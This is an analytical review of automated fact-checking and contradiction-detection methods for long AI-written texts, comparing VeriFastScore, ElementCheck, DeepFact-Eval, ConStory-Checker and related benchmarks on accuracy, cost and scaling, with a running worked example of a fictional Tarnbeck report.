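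GPT-4o, a larger model prompted with instructions and three worked examples, did much worse at the same task than the small model trained for it. It missed 71% of VeriScore's claims, listed no claims for about 29% of responses, and reached a correlation of only 0.33. Part of the gap probably comes from using VeriScore's claims as the target, since the small model had thousands of examples of what VeriScore counts as a claim and GPT-4o had three. The empty lists are a failure by any standard, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its performance is weak evidence of what current models could do from a prompt.

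Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but the average times they give, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a ratio of 4.5. Both figures could be right if 6.6 is an average of the speedups on individual responses.

All these correlations measure agreement with VeriScore, whose verdicts are sometimes wrong. A model trained on those verdicts can learn VeriScore's mistakes. A manual review of 401 claims found that VeriFastScore had invented none of them but had missed claims in 29% of the responses reviewed.

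VeriScore also judges each claim separately, so its labels could not train the new model to detect conflicts between claims. VeriFastScore might mark both dates in the Tarnbeck report as supported even with pages 2 and 25 in the same prompt.

The responses in these tests averaged 300 to 370 tokens, or about half a page. At the same ratio of evidence to text, the 20,000-token Tarnbeck report would need a prompt of nearly 290,000 tokens, but Llama 3.1 has a context window of about 128,000. The program would have to divide the report into parts, and the part containing page 25 might not include the company's name.

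### ElementCheck: splitting only the difficult sentences

Another way to save work is to search less. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from larger chunks of text instead of single sentences. The model judges claims from memory when it is confident, and the program searches the web only for the rest, collecting whole pages instead of short extracts. If the model is confident but wrong, no search takes place to correct the error.

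*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) keeps sentences whole unless they look complicated. It discards sentences that contain nothing to check and replaces words such as "it" with the names they stand for. A model then lists the entities in each sentence and links every pair that the sentence explicitly connects. The result is a graph, with entities as points and their connections as lines.

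The first sentence about Tarnbeck on page 25 might give these links:

- Tarnbeck Robotics – third year
- Tarnbeck Robotics – 40 employees
- Tarnbeck Robotics – contract
- contract – port of Hull
- contract – 2019

ElementCheck measures the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two points that are farthest apart. Here the diameter is 3, and one such route runs from "third year" through Tarnbeck and the contract to the port. The graph is also connected, so a route exists between any two points.

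If the graph is connected and its diameter is at most 3, the model checks the whole sentence against ten search extracts. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context. For example, if the sentence also named the port's owner, the diameter would be 4 and ElementCheck would check each link separately.

Each link can be supported, refuted or unresolved. The program rejects the sentence if any link is refuted and accepts it if the evidence supports every link. When some links remain unresolved, the program groups neighbouring ones, writes a complete claim for each group and runs a new search. If only the number of employees were unresolved, it would search for something like "Tarnbeck Robotics had 40 employees in 2019" and would not recheck the rest of the sentence.

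To test the program, Wang and colleagues matched the claims that human annotators had judged for FaStFact to their original sentences, which gave 5,020 sentences from 380 responses averaging 465 words each. They added two sets of scientific texts. About 82% of the 5,020 sentences were supported, so a verifier that accepted everything would agree with the annotators about 82% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of supported sentences that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 50%.

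In the comparison below, all the programs run on GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which uses its own model. Coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict. The accuracy figures are averages over three collections, and the costs come from the 380 responses.

| | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Searches per response | Tokens per response, read and written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 94.0 | 58,900 |
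| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 33.6 | 30,800 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% | 19.6 | not reported |
| FaStFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 4.7 | 22,800 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 21.3 | 25,400 |

ElementCheck was about as accurate as VeriScore, covered more sentences, and used 18% fewer tokens and 37% fewer searches. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact all covered, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4% at telling supported sentences from the rest. ElementCheck was better at separating refuted sentences from unresolved ones. Its lead was larger with some other models, such as Qwen3-235B, where its balanced accuracy was 70.4%, against 62.7% for VeriScore.

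VeriFastScore did worse than VeriScore when judged against human labels instead of VeriScore's own. The comparison is rough because VeriScore ran on a different model in this test than the one that produced VeriFastScore's training labels.

None of these programs is accurate enough to rely on for single sentences. On the 5,020 sentences, ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini accepted 87% of the supported ones and rejected 56% of the unsupported ones. In every 1,000 sentences with this mix, 184 would be unsupported. ElementCheck would flag about 103 of those, along with 110 supported sentences. With GPT-5.1, it would flag 147 of the unsupported sentences but also 269 supported ones, so a person would have to check more than 400 flags, about two thirds of them false alarms.

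The second search accounts for much of ElementCheck's accuracy. In a version that applied the longer route to every sentence, re-checking the unresolved parts raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Fetching 20 extracts instead of 10, or using whole web pages, did not help. The extra text may have interfered with verification.

The graph matters less. Using it to choose sentences cut the share that needed re-checking from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy. But it did only slightly better than other selection rules when Wang and colleagues sent the same number of sentences down the longer route without the second search. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% with the graph, and between 65.1% and 65.7% when sentences were chosen at random, by length or by number of entities.

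ElementCheck preserves the context inside a sentence, but it doesn't link one sentence to another, so it doesn't connect the founding year on page 2 to the third year on page 25. Wang and colleagues list reasoning across paragraphs among the things it only partly handles.

### The cost of one long reading

A verifier could take in both pages by reading the whole report at once, but reading becomes more expensive per token as the text grows. The reason is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. For every token i, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It compares the query with the key of every token up to and including i, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

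output(i) = Σ w(i,j) × v(j), for all j from 1 to i

The weight w(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d), where d is the number of entries in each query, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The query for "third year" on page 25 can therefore match the key for "2011" on page 2 directly.

The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a text of n tokens needs n × (n + 1) / 2 comparisons. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. Llama 3.1 8B repeats the process 1,024 times with different queries and keys, in 32 layers of 32 parallel units each. The rest of its computation grows only in proportion to length.

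| Prompt | Tokens | Comparisons, each time | Attention compared with the rest of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average VeriFastScore prompt | 4,400 | 10 million | 0.08 times |
| Tarnbeck report alone | 20,000 | 200 million | 0.4 times |
| Tarnbeck report with search extracts | 290,000 | 42 billion | 5 times |

The last column is an estimate from the model's published dimensions, and the last row ignores the limit on the model's context window. Attention adds little to the total computation for short prompts but accounts for most of it for the longest prompt. A prompt 66 times as long as the average one needs about 390 times the computation. Users may not notice, because model providers usually charge a flat price per token, although some have charged a higher rate above a threshold such as 200,000 tokens.

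Splitting the same 290,000 tokens into separate prompts of 200 tokens would reduce the 42 billion comparisons to 29 million, which is why checking claims one by one takes so little computation. The reduction comes from leaving out nearly all the comparisons between distant passages, including the one between pages 2 and 25.

Developers have several ways to make long readings cheaper:

- **Better use of memory.** FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes exactly the same result in small blocks, without storing the full table of comparisons. It saves time and a great deal of memory, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length.
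- **Sliding windows.** Each token looks back only a fixed distance, so the cost grows in proportion to length. Google's Gemma 3 uses a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers. Pages 2 and 25 are about 15,000 tokens apart, so only the remaining layers can compare them directly.
- **Selection.** DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models that Wang and colleagues used to run ElementCheck, has a small component that scores all the earlier tokens. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The scoring is still quadratic but much cheaper, and the model can miss a connection if the scores are wrong.
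- **Running summaries.** Some layers replace the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size, which they update after every token. The cost grows in proportion to length, but the summary can lose details such as a founding year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses layers like this for three out of every four and ordinary attention for the fourth.

All but the first of these methods save computation by fully comparing fewer tokens or by compressing earlier text. Tests of judges on longer texts address the separate question of how accurately models use long texts in practice.

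Theorists had proved that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time in general, even approximately, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it and a weaker version with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention, but those proofs no longer rule one out.

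## DeepFact: checking research reports with hundreds of claims

Reports by research agents are harder to check than biographies. A single page is enough to check most facts in a biography, such as a date of birth. A research report can contain hundreds of claims, many of them from technical papers, and its conclusions often depend on several documents.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, give the example of a report on scheduling construction projects that calls reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" for projects with a lot of uncertainty. No single page could confirm this, so an expert went through recent surveys of the field. The surveys praised reinforcement learning but did not rank it above the alternatives, so the expert marked the claim inconclusive.

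### How well experts label claims

Researchers usually measure a verifier against human judgments. To find out whether people can reliably judge research reports, Huang and colleagues first tried to check some themselves. They give no accuracy figures for this pilot, but they describe what went wrong.

Checking a single difficult claim could take hours because it meant tracing the claim through scattered technical sources. In one example, a report says that some researchers train reward models to evaluate long texts, and it cites a paper that says this about an earlier work. But the earlier work uses existing language models as judges and doesn't train a reward model, so anyone who read only the cited paper would have approved the claim.

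Experts also became slower and less accurate when they moved even slightly outside their speciality. For example, a researcher who works on reinforcement learning for language models might have to check a report on retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers, without knowing that literature well enough to judge the details quickly. Experts who had changed topics had similar trouble with papers published in their old area since they left. Adding a second annotator didn't help much, because annotators from a neighbouring speciality tended to defer to the first one. Annotators also became less attentive after the first several claims.

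Huang and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in the main study. They recruited doctoral students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six questions on subjects they had published on, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then labelled about 40 sentences per report.

These sentences included 143 hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had confirmed 23 of them as true and planted an error in each of the other 120. For example, one report said that farm soils contain about one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacteria, and the altered version said one per 300.

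The experts judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Just 23 of the claims were true, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, and at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they accepted. This is good evidence that experts miss subtle errors, but their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims could be quite different.

### Labels that a verifier can dispute

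If expert labels are unreliable, a verifier can lose points for being right. Huang and colleagues therefore let verifiers dispute the labels in their benchmark, the set of labelled claims they use for testing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts label each claim.
2. A verifier judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the case for the existing label and changes the label if the verifier's case is stronger. In the main experiment, the auditors were the experts themselves.
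4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier gets its score on that version.

SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, disputed the labels in the first round. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, disputed them in the next two, running first on GPT-4.1 and then on the stronger GPT-5. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

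The experts did more than copy the agents. After the first round, they were right about 80% of the hidden claims, which was better than they had done alone and better than SmolAgents' 73%. In 40 cases the agent was right and the expert had been wrong, and the expert switched in 32 of them. In 23 cases the expert had been right and the agent was wrong, and the expert kept the correct label in 19. In 16 more cases both were wrong and the label stayed wrong.

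The whole benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking all 300 claims in a single report would take about 127 hours and cost about $3,800 at the experts' average pay of $30 an hour. Most of the work went into the first labels. On the 621 claims in the test set, the three rounds of disputes took about a third of the experts' time.

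Agents might eventually take over some of the auditing. When one agent audited another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts on the hidden claims were more accurate than the audited agent's own, even when the auditor was the weaker agent. But an auditor can only choose between the cases it is given, so further improvement depends on verifiers that find new evidence.

### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

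DeepFact-Eval judges whole sentences, copied word for word from the report. A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is.

The agent starts by reading the full report and extracting the context relevant to the sentence. For the sentence about Tarnbeck's third year on page 25, this could include the company's name from page 23 and the founding year from page 2. VeriScore's window of about five sentences would include neither.

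Next, the agent writes up to five search queries that cover the subject broadly. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises them. Because a summary can leave out a detail that matters, the agent writes follow-up questions for each document, such as which groups a study compared. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. Finally, it gives a verdict and an explanation based on the documents.

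DeepFact-Eval's task is to compare each sentence with outside sources, though it might also detect that pages 2 and 25 of the Tarnbeck report contradict each other, since it processes both. A sentence counts as "supported" only if no equally credible source contradicts it. Like VeriScore's rule on conflicting search results, this requirement helps only if the search for the page 25 claim returns both the official register and the magazine article.

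### Accuracy and cost

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with several other verifiers on the 621 test claims, all running on GPT-4.1. The fourth column below is calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall, so it is approximate.

| | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | negligible |
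| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 76% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | 56% | $0.21 |

About 61% of the test claims were supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both VeriScore and SAFE. Both rejected unsupported claims about as often as DeepFact-Eval did, but they also rejected about 60% of the supported ones. They use only short search extracts, which rarely contain enough information to confirm a technical claim. The scoring method may also have lowered their results, because both programs split sentences into claims, and a single rejected claim meant the whole sentence was counted as rejected.

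By contrast, GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the study used as a verifier, accepted almost every claim, apparently because it treated documents on the right topic as support. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without making it more accurate.

Checking related claims in groups of ten cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by more than 80%, but the share of unsupported claims it rejected dropped from about 76% to 56%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, but all of it was on unsupported claims, so it matters a great deal to anyone using the verifier to find errors.

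The full version reads about 517,000 tokens per claim. Checking 300 claims in the Tarnbeck report would take 155 million tokens and cost about $350, or about $63 with claims in groups of ten. Only 6 million of those tokens would come from reading the 20,000-token report once for each claim, but that part grows with the square of the report's length, as it does for VeriScore's trained extractor.

Human checking would cost $3,800, about ten times as much as the full version. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5 and fell to 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

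### Does disputing the labels favour the verifier?

A verifier can dispute only the labels it disagrees with. Each accepted dispute therefore changes the mark on one of its answers from wrong to right, so a round of disputes can raise the verifier's score but can't lower it. Any mistakes the verifier shares with the labels stay hidden.

DeepFact-Eval disputed the labels in two of the three rounds. VeriScore, SAFE and GPT-Researcher had no chance to dispute them and were scored on labels that DeepFact-Eval had helped revise. Huang and colleagues say they ran no further rounds because none of these verifiers beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

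The effect on the score could be large. In the last round, experts had to review 182 of the 621 test claims. If DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 gave a different verdict from the label on all 182, it matched the labels on about 71% of claims before the audit. Its final score was 87.2%. The real increase may have been smaller, because some of the differences could have been between "inconclusive" and "contradicted", which the final scoring treats as the same verdict, unsupported.

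Much of this increase probably reflects better labels. The hidden claims had answers that no verifier could change, and the experts' accuracy on them rose by 30 percentage points. DeepFact-Eval also did at least as well as every rival on those claims, so it probably deserves first place. The size of its lead is less certain, because the remaining label errors are more likely to match DeepFact-Eval's verdicts than a rival's.

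Two further checks in the paper don't settle this. One recalculated the lead over GPT-Researcher on random selections of the 15 test reports and gave 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 23.3). This accounts for luck in the choice of reports, but every selection used the same revised labels.

The other check used SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that DeepFact-Eval had no part in labelling. The verifier agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After experts reviewed the 29 disagreements, the researchers raised their estimate of the verifier's accuracy to 94.7%. But nobody reviewed the 159 claims where the verifier and the labels agreed, so this correction could again only raise the score.

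Huang and colleagues do have several safeguards against drift towards one verifier's habits:

- The hidden claims show whether each new version of the labels is more accurate than the last.
- The experts don't know how good each agent is, and their instructions warn that both the agents and their own earlier labels contain mistakes.
- Each version of the benchmark has a number and a list of changes, so that researchers can compare verifiers on the same version.
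- Experts review the labels again once agents' revisions have changed more than 5% of them.

They also tested a stricter rule that changed a label only if a human auditor and an agent auditor both agreed. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

Another rule, meant to save expert time, could make the bias worse. A new verifier may dispute labels only if it first beats the current benchmark on the hidden claims. A weaker verifier therefore couldn't dispute a label even if it were right about a claim everyone else got wrong. A fairer comparison would give every verifier a round of disputes, or use a separate set of reports whose labels none of them had disputed.

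### Checking citations

It takes less work to check a report by opening each cited page and seeing whether it supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a judge gives a passage 1 if the cited page supports its facts and 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain. This method requires no search, but it can't check claims without citations. It would also have accepted the claim about reward models, because the cited paper makes the same claim.

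A failed citation check doesn't show that a claim is false either. *Deep FinResearch Bench* summarizes the share of claims without adequate support as 10% to 20%, but its detailed results vary much more. When the agents followed one firm's report format, the share ranged from 14% for OpenAI's agent to 47% for Grok's. With a second firm's format, it ranged from 17% to 59%.

Some of these failures came from broken links, pages whose content changes, or links to a general page instead of a specific one. Problems like these affected 43% of the claims that Google's Gemini agent made in the second format. In other cases, the claim was true, such as a correct figure for the number of Amazon shares, but the page didn't mention it.

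The same paper used web searches to check reports by human analysts, which often lack citations. For one firm, the searches supported 76% of the claims and contradicted 5%, though some of those apparent errors came from rounding or conflicting sources. These figures measure whether claims are true, so they aren't comparable with the citation results for the AI-written reports.

The evaluator that Wu and colleagues built for CompareDR gives each claim one verdict on its citation and another on its truth. The citation verdict uses only the cited pages, even if the evaluator finds a good source elsewhere, while the truth verdict can use anything it finds. The Synopsys claim, whose cited source doesn't exist, should therefore pass on truth and fail on citation. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of search agents on everyday questions, also measures agreement with the cited page separately from correctness.

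One report in CompareDR compares ways of removing alcohol from wine. It cites a study to support the temperatures it gives for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study describes a different technology with different operating conditions. After finding the mismatch, the evaluator lowered the report's score for evidence from 4 to 3 out of 5.

Checks like this did not improve the evaluator's overall choices between reports. It agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs with or without them. This may only mean that a preference between two long reports seldom depends on a single claim. The checks also introduced some errors, since the evaluator sometimes gave a lower score because it could not open a source.

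The accuracy of a fact check depends on its sources. In their experiment with planted documents, Zhu and colleagues also had an agent check each claim in the finished reports. The agent searched the same material, including the planted documents. Its checks reduced the number of reports with the false conclusion but did not eliminate them.

### Checking only some of the claims

Thorough checks use a lot of resources, so evaluators often check only some of the claims. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a report into segments and extracts statements with details that can be checked by searching, such as numbers, dates, events and people. The nine systems tested averaged between 25 and 87 such statements per report. An agent searches for evidence on each statement, with the surrounding segment as context, and marks it right, wrong or unknown.

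Between 59% and 82% of the statements were right, depending on the system, and unknown ones were more common than wrong ones. The agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. Wang and colleagues then had an expert re-examine 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2, and the expert found the agent right in 70% of them. As with SciFact, nobody re-examined the statements on which the agent and the experts had agreed.

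CompareDR checks only claims that could change a judgement. Its checking model used about 108 million recorded tokens for 360 reports, or about 300,000 per report, which is less than DeepFact-Eval reads to check one claim.

To choose which claims to give their experts, Huang and colleagues rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5 and took most of the sample from the top two levels. Within each level, they favoured claims that SmolAgents had marked as unsupported. This directs expert time to the claims most likely to matter, but it distorts the apparent error rate. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported, and the share in the full reports was probably lower. Choosing by risk also tends to miss errors that the first verifier accepted.

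A random sample avoids this distortion, but it is bad at finding rare errors. Suppose that 5 of the 300 claims in the Tarnbeck report are false and a verifier checks 30 claims at random. The chance that it misses all five is:

(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) ≈ 0.59

So the sample contains no false claims about 59% of the time. The verifier would have to check 135 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five false claims, and 297 for a 95% chance of including all five.

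These figures assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. If it were as accurate as DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, it would find none of the five false claims about 67% of the time. It would also wrongly reject three or four true claims in an average sample. Checking all 300 claims would catch about four of the five false ones but would also flag about 35 true ones.

A random sample is more useful for judging whether a report is broadly reliable. If 27% of the claims were false, a sample of 30 would contain about eight false ones. But even if all 30 sampled claims are true, the report could easily contain 20 or more false ones.

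Sampling is even less likely to catch a contradiction, because the sample has to include both claims. A random sample of 30 from the 300 claims would include both the founding year on page 2 and the third year on page 25 only about 1% of the time.

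## ConStory-Checker and Policy Central: comparing passages to find contradictions

A text with n statements has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs that could contradict each other, so 100 statements make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Checking every pair in a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Hardly any of these pairs are contradictions. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a test with 56 claims from medical papers, which make 1,540 pairs. Only three of those pairs are contradictions. In one of them, the first claim is that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer, and the second is that it raises the risk.

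### Reading a text in pairs of parts

A verifier can compare every pair of statements without making a separate call for each pair. It can cut the text into parts small enough for two to fit in its context window, then read each part together with every other part. For example, if the text has 100,000 tokens and the verifier can read 10,000 at a time, cutting the text into 20 parts of 5,000 tokens gives 190 pairs of parts. Any two statements appear together in at least one of these pairs. The verifier reads 190 × 10,000 = 1.9 million tokens in total, which is 19 times the length of the text.

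For a text of N tokens in p parts, the total is:

tokens read = p × (p − 1) / 2 × 2N / p = (p − 1) × N

If the window stays the same, a longer text needs more parts, so the reading still grows roughly with the square of the length:

| Length in tokens | Parts of 5,000 tokens | Pairs of parts | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 6 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 190 | 1.9 million |
| 200,000 | 40 | 780 | 7.8 million |

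The first row matches the length of the Tarnbeck report. The two dates are on page 2, in the first part, and page 25, in the last part, so one of the six calls would contain both.

This method takes more computation than reading the whole text at once. For the 100,000-token text, it makes about 1.9 times as many attention comparisons and needs 19 times as much of the other computation. It is useful when the text doesn't fit in the context window, or when the verifier is more accurate on short prompts. It can miss conflicts that appear only when three or more claims are considered together, if those claims are spread across at least three parts.

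### How ConStory-Checker works

ConStory-Checker is the program that Li and colleagues used to find the errors in *Lost in Stories*, published in March 2026. Its judge is o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Li and colleagues describe four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The judge scans the story for suspect passages in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. Each category has its own prompt, which lists things to look for, such as two different durations for the same journey.
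2. **Pairing.** The judge compares the suspect passages with one another and classes each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. **Evidence.** For each contradiction, the judge records the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason they conflict.
4. **Report.** The program saves the results in a fixed format, so that anyone can look up the quotations.

Extraction keeps the number of pairs small. If the judge picks out 20 passages from a story with 1,000 statements, it has 190 pairs to compare instead of 499,500. But if it misses a passage in the first stage, no later stage can recover it.

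The published prompts suggest that the first two stages happen together. Each prompt requires the judge to give a suspect sentence and the sentence it contradicts in the same answer, so the judge has to detect the conflict while reading. A 9,000-word story is about 12,000 tokens, so running five prompts on it means reading about 60,000 tokens.

Some of the contradictions ConStory-Checker reports are clear, such as a character whose eyes are blue in one paragraph and emerald in another. Others are doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator started hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says "about six years". The checker reports a contradiction between ten years and six. But someone who started around 1990 would have been hitchhiking for six years in 1996, so the two statements agree if the story is set then.

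### Scores on 2,000 story prompts

The benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. o4-mini wrote the prompts from existing stories in seven public collections. Of these, 751 give only a plot idea, such as a dog that has to switch from table scraps to a strict diet. Another 432 supply an opening to continue, 422 supply an outline to expand, and 395 specify the beginning and the end.

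The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with two errors scores 2.5, and lower is better. These are some of the results:

| | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
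| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |

The checker found about one error per 11 stories by GPT-5. It found the same rate per story for GPT-4o, which wrote about a seventh as much text. For most models, error density was highest on the prompts that gave only a plot idea.

These scores count types of error rather than individual errors. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, looked at the released code and found that it counts how many of the 19 types occur at least once in a story. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the score in the same way. If five characters in a story change eye colour, that therefore counts as one error, and no story can have more than 19.

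### Length, position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every pair of statements were equally likely to clash, errors would grow faster, with the square of the length.

The measurement could be part of the reason. Counting error types hides repeated errors, and a judge may stop listing errors before it has found them all. In Wan and Chen's test on complete stories, the judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. It reported only 2.5 times as many contradictions in stories five times as long, and Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge.

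They therefore had the judge still read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages fell in roughly the last 10,000 words. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the stories chapter by chapter from a running summary. Measured this way, its stories had 6.7 contradictions per 10,000 words at a length of 10,000 words, and about 9 at lengths from 20,000 to 100,000 words. At a constant density, the total number of contradictions grows in proportion to length, so the original finding may hold for much longer stories too.

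Li and colleagues also recorded where the conflicting passages were. For six of the seven error types they report on, the first passage came on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story, and the one contradicting it came 34% to 49% of the way through. The gap between them was 23% to 31% of the story, or 2,100 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For the seventh type, shifts of narrative perspective, the gap was much smaller, at about 5% of the story.

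The averages don't establish the paper's conclusion that errors tend to appear around the middle, because errors spread evenly through a story would also have an average position of 50%. A better comparison is with two positions chosen at random. On average, these would be 33% of the story apart, and the later one would be 67% of the way through. The actual distances between contradictory passages are only a little shorter than that, but the contradictions come much earlier. Perhaps models contradict themselves early in stories, whereas unsupported facts in biographies become more common towards the end. Or perhaps the judge checks the later pages less thoroughly.

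Errors were also more common where the generator was uncertain. The measure was entropy, calculated from the probabilities p(i) that the model gives to the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two tokens. In stories by a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors and 1.14 in the text as a whole. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 1.28 and 1.07.

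Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy as a signal to run a check. This would take little extra computation, since the generator already calculates the probabilities. But errors often occur in passages about names, dates and quantities, where many continuations are possible even when the model gets them right. A fair test would compare the entropy of wrong dates with that of correct dates, rather than with that of the whole text.

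### Contradictions that the judge misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. ConStory-Checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 matched deliberate ones, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 88%. Recall was 62.5% for factual details but only 35% for narrative style. The precision may be slightly understated, because any unplanned error the checker correctly found would count as a false alarm.

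Two professional web novelists read the same stories and did much worse. Their average recall was 13.9% according to the paper's table and 17.1% according to its text. They earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. At the length the benchmark asks for, 200 stories would total about 1.8 million words, which would take 120 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So either the stories were much shorter or the novelists skimmed them. If they skimmed, their recall is weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

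The more serious problem is that every contradiction o4-mini misses counts as consistency. A stronger generator may make subtler errors, and o4-mini would then miss a larger share of them, which could distort the ranking. If it missed 45% of every model's errors, all the scores would be too low by the same factor and the ranking would still be right. GPT-5's score of 0.113 could mean that it rarely contradicts itself, or that o4-mini, an older and smaller model, misses its contradictions.

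Scores for the same generator differed widely between two studies that used different judges. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, kept o4-mini as the judge and tested newer generators. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.3 on five stories of about 12,000 words written from plot ideas. Wan and Chen tested it on 100 prompts of this kind, with somewhat shorter stories and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. It scored 6.2 with the same counting method and 9.3 when they counted every contradiction. The prompts and the judge's instructions also differed, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

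Some of the extra errors are probably false alarms. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements into stories, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported six of them as the type of contradiction under test. It also reported all 120 openly contradictory pairs they inserted, even when about 100,000 words separated the two statements. A weaker judge had found 93% of planted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. Planted statements are easy to notice, so even the stronger judge may miss many natural errors.

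Scores for other recent models are low but rest on very few errors. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, used 38 of the prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 |

If the stories averaged 9,000 words, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to about two errors across all 38 stories. In the *ConWriter* test, which used 20 prompts, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.079 at about 12,000 words and GPT-5 scored 0.204. That is two errors against five, too small a difference to show which model is more consistent. The scores also can't be compared with the original table, because the prompts differ and *MUSE* used a different judge.

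### Policy Central: choosing pairs from 193 million

The judge can choose what to compare as it reads a story, because the whole story fits in one prompt. A large collection of documents doesn't fit, so a program has to choose the pairs to compare first. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, October 2026) describes a system that does this for the written rules of a US police department. People wrote these rules, not language models, but the paper is useful here because it measures the cost of two ways of choosing pairs and how many conflicts each one misses.

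The 78 documents in the cost measurements have 19,646 sections, which make about 193 million pairs. The system labels a pair as conflicting, redundant, merely similar or unrelated. In one real conflict, one section requires two hours of refresher training a year and another requires four.

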